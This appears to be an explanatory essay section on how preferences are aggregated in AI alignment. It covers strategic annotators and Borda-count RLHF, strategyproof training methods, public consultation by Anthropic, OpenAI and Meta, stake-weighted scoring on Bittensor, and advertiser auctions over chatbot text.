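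When there are more than two possible answers, annotators can manipulate pooled training in another way, by misreporting their preferences. As Freedman (2026) explains in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard RLHF implicitly ranks answers by Borda count, the number of comparisons each answer wins. Suppose three annotators rank presenting both sides first, giving an opinion second and declining last, while two others rank giving an opinion first, presenting both sides second and declining last. If everyone compares every pair, "both sides" wins 8 comparisons, "opinion" 7 and "decline" none. The two can change the result by pretending to prefer declining to presenting both sides. "Opinion" then comes first with 7 wins, ahead of "both sides" with 6 and "decline" with 2. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic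 once they understand how the developer combines their choices, but it is unclear how many act this way. A contractor paid by the task may have little interest in the outcome, whereas a campaign that recruits users to rate a chatbot's answers about its candidate has a strong interest in it.

### Training that resists strategic annotators

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. But a fully strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total welfare for k annotators, or a fifth for a group of five. This limit follows from a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that such a method must either always follow one fixed person's preferences or only ever choose between two fixed options.

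They therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof. It estimates each annotator's preferences separately, takes the median of these estimates for each feature, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic reading of the remaining uncertainty. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. If everyone is honest, the loss compared with the best possible result is at most of the order of

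√(d/k) + k·√(d/n)

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well each annotator's examples cover the relevant behaviour. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of a mean, and it falls as more people take part. The second comes from errors in estimating each person's preferences, and it rises with the number of people. Going from 100 annotators to 400 halves the first term, but each person must then make sixteen times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing. The method therefore suits a few hundred dedicated annotators better than a public survey in which each person answers a handful of questions.

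Because each annotator contributes one estimate to the median, annotators no longer gain weight by making more comparisons. They could still gain it by opening more accounts, so the developer would have to check identities. The guarantees also assume that a model can vary each feature independently, which is doubtful for features such as detail and brevity. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments.

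Wojtowicz and colleagues are more optimistic. They show that even standard pooled training is strategyproof if annotators always choose the answer they prefer, because a bare choice leaves no room to exaggerate. Real annotators are less consistent, so someone who slightly prefers balanced answers might choose them 70 percent of the time and could gain by choosing them every time. A developer can remove this incentive by recording only which side each person takes on each query, then following the side of one person picked at random. Theorists call this rule a random dictatorship, and a single model can reproduce its average effect without picking anyone at random.

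The rule can also yield an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible total welfare when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, because the draw usually favours the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested it on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and found only limited losses. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction and differed in how strongly they felt.

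Pooled training, the random dictatorship and the rule that maximizes total welfare all left some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data worse off than if the model had picked answers at random. A developer can prevent this by setting a floor for everyone's welfare, which in effect gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Average welfare falls as the floor rises, mainly because of a small number of people who are hard to satisfy. The floor is a more precise version of the extra consideration that Bachmann and colleagues suggest for the people a system affects most, but someone still has to choose its level.

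Freedman would make the voting explicit. Her system learns a small reward model for each person and assembles some of these models into a jury. The jurors rank candidate answers, and a known voting rule determines the winner. Each juror has one ballot, outsiders can inspect the rule, and the developer can easily add jurors as values change. Her tests used simulated annotators with the supposed values of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and both the voting rule and the choice of jurors could change the outcome substantially. Whoever picks the jury therefore has influence similar to a labour contractor's over pooled data, though this influence is easier to see.

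### Consulting the public about the rules

Anthropic made the best-known attempt to train a model on rules from the public. In 2023 it ran Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, matching the national population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used the online tool Polis to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant or hateful statements, reworded the rest as instructions and trained a small model on them.

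Each vote counted once, but the rule for choosing statements favoured agreement between groups with different opinions by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed. Suppose one group has 800 members and another has 200. A statement that 90 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second support scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement that 65 percent of each group support scores 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42 and ranks higher, although 65 percent of all participants support it and 80 percent support the first statement. As in Community Notes, a member of the smaller group affects the result more than a member of the larger group.

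The public's list shared roughly half of its ideas with Anthropic's own, and put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than one trained on the standard constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic kept its own constitution, but in 2024 it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, a small change compared with what participants had proposed.

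By the time OpenAI published *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people. For its 2025 collective alignment project, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, but never read the Model Spec itself. If OpenAI simply pooled the rankings, someone who finished 20 prompts had four times the weight of someone who stopped at five.

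To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of public approval than it sounds if agreement was counted pair by pair, because two random rankings would then agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranking model on human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the document. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

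OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns and kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally and adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant. It also warned that proposals to change rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

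Meta's Community Forums gave people more time to think. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on generative AI, using a Deliberative Poll of 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Each participant's answers counted equally within their country's results. Most accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations or act like a human as long as users knew. Meta chose the subject and treated the results as advice, and it is hard to trace any particular change in its models to them. Later forums covered AI agents, and other companies have joined Meta as sponsors.

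Since Anthropic's 2023 experiment, nothing comparable has determined the rules of a leading model. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment. But these projects all come late in a model's development. Bachmann and colleagues point out that people could also have a say in whether to build a system for a given purpose, which data to collect and what to train it to optimize. A few people at the developer usually make those decisions.

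### Weighting by stake on Bittensor

Bittensor openly weights input by money. The network is divided into subnets, each for a task such as generating text or images. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 of them in March 2026. In each subnet, "miners" run AI models and "validators" score their work. The network pays out newly created tokens, with 41 percent going to miners, 41 percent to validators and 18 percent to the subnet's owner, who writes the scoring rules. Each validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, which is the number of tokens it has locked up, including any that other holders have delegated to it.

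Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out the rule for combining the scores. For each miner j, the network calculates a benchmark, which is the highest score w such that validators with at least a fraction κ of the stake gave the miner w or more. With κ at one half, this is the stake-weighted median. Any score above the benchmark is cut down to it, while scores below it stay as they are. The network then adds up the scores, weighted by stake:

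Rⱼ = Σᵢ Sᵢ·W̄ᵢⱼ

Here Sᵢ is validator i's stake and W̄ᵢⱼ is the validator's score for miner j after the cut. Dividing Rⱼ by the total for all miners gives miner j's share of the tokens allotted to miners.

Suppose one large and four small validators score two miners, X and Y. Each small validator gives X 0.8 and Y 0.2, and the large one gives X 0.1 and Y 0.9. The table shows how the tokens are divided when the large validator holds 40 or 60 percent of the stake.

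| Large validator's stake | Benchmark for X | Benchmark for Y | X's share | Y's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 72% | 28% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% |

If the large validator holds 40 percent of the stake, it can't inflate Y's reward, because the benchmark cuts its score of 0.9 to 0.2. This is how the median protects against exaggeration. If the large validator holds 60 percent, the benchmark instead cuts the small validators' scores for X. A plain stake-weighted average would have left X with 38 percent of the tokens, so the rule magnifies a majority holder's power. Bittensor claims to resist manipulation only when honest validators hold a majority of the stake.

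Validators also have a reason to follow the majority. They build up "bonds" with the miners they score well, and earn according to these bonds and the miners' success. Each bond is a running average of the validator's evaluations. A validator that scores a miner above the benchmark pays a penalty, which discourages favouring friends but also punishes a validator that correctly spots a good miner before the others do. If validators are judging which answer about abortion is better, the rule rewards them for predicting what the largest holders think.

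Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how concentrated the stake was. They collected daily records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets that existed between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake, and in more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets held a majority. Among validators, the only wallets whose stake counts in the scoring, the top 1 percent held about 66 percent in the median subnet. As with DAO tokens, wallets do not correspond one-to-one with people, and a validator's stake may belong to many people who delegated it. Delegation makes ownership less concentrated than the figures suggest, but it does not spread the power to score.

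Stake also predicted earnings much better than quality did. The correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95 for validators, while the correlation between miners' rewards and how much validators trusted their work was only 0.10 to 0.30. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, so they have an interest in pointing out a rival's faults. Their data also end just before an upgrade that changed how the network values subnets, and stake may be distributed differently now. They propose capping the stake that counts per wallet at the 88th percentile, which would make a majority harder to assemble unless large holders spread their tokens over more wallets.

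Bittensor's token holders vote by stake, but a few insiders still control the network. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, only a group called the Triumvirate can upgrade the blockchain, and the Rao Foundation runs the computers that maintain it. A co-founder has published a plan to decentralize the network fully by about December 2027.

### Bidding for influence over a model's words

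Some economists have proposed letting advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's text directly. In a 2024 design by Paul Dütting and colleagues, each advertiser has its own language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word. The system combines these in proportion to the advertisers' bids:

q = (b₁·p₁ + b₂·p₂ + … + bₙ·pₙ) / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

Here bᵢ is advertiser i's bid and pᵢ is the probability its model gives a word. The combined probability is the weighted average from the first section, with money as the weight. If a hotel bids $3 and its model gives "beach" a probability of 0.8, while an airline bids $1 and its model gives it 0.2, the combined probability is 0.65. The process repeats for each word.

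Ermis Soumalias and colleagues proposed a different auction in the same year. Their system looks for a reply that the advertisers value highly but that stays close to what the chatbot would have written without them. It charges advertisers in a way that makes it unprofitable to lie about how much a reply is worth to them. Users don't get a bid, and they benefit only because the system penalizes replies that stray too far from the original.

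The case for such auctions is that advertising could pay for free access, and that an open auction is easier to regulate than a private deal between a company and a chatbot's developer. Clear labelling might make them tolerable in answers about hotels, but in answers about elections or religion the same formula would let the highest bidder decide how a model describes that bidder's opponents. No major developer is known to sell influence over the wording of its model's answers this way. When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said they would be labelled and kept separate from the answers, and would not influence them, though it can change this policy.

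### Advice, binding decisions and the last word

*Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for judging how democratically an organization makes decisions in a given area. Its levels run from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. How much power a process has is separate from how equally it treats its participants. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Meta's projects treated participants roughly equally but belong near the consultation end, because the company decided what to do with the results. Bittensor's scores have more direct power because they determine payments automatically, but the people who cast them have far from equal influence.

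Ovadya and colleagues regard Meta's and Anthropic's pilots as a promising direction. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* found that nobody has yet put community governance of alignment into practice. One technical obstacle is that AI developers train their models on their own computers, where no smart contract can make them follow the result of a vote. In a DAO, by contrast, a vote can bind because the smart contract that counts it also controls the money.

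The survey suggests a way around this. A developer could deposit money with a smart contract and lose the deposit unless it proves that it trained the model as the vote required. Such proof is difficult to produce. One method is to let others rerun any disputed step of the training and compare results, but two computers may run the same step correctly and still get different results because they round numbers and add them in different orders. If a computer keeps only two significant digits, 100 + 4 rounds to 100, and adding another 4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 100 + 8 rounds to 110. Training a large model involves an enormous number of such steps and far more data than answering a question does. Researchers can force computers to add in a fixed order or accept small differences, but according to the survey, current methods are far from able to handle the most advanced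 models.

Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer followed a certain procedure. A model trained on a rule to present both sides of the abortion question might still favour one, so someone would have to test its answers. The developer could also train a model correctly and then release a different one, unless users could check which model was answering them.

The other obstacle is that developers want to make the final decisions themselves, for which OpenAI gives several reasons. Participants judged single answers, so they could not weigh dangers that appear only at scale. One persuasive political message may look harmless to a rater, but a rule permitting such messages could help someone manipulate millions of voters. Participants also judged each behaviour separately, for example rating erotic content without considering the safety of children. OpenAI also had to consider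 whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended, and product changes that were already under way.

The argument about scale is good, and it would justify expert advice or a veto over dangerous rules even in an otherwise binding process. It doesn't explain why the developer should hold the veto, and product plans are a much weaker reason than safety to overrule the public. A less flattering explanation in the survey is that AI companies have little commercial incentive to give up control unless regulators or competitors push them. Some have adopted unusual corporate structures meant to protect the public interest, but these have proved vulnerable to pressure from large investors and suppliers of computing power. OpenAI published the participants' responses, so outsiders can check what the public said, but its review of which proposals to adopt took place inside the company.
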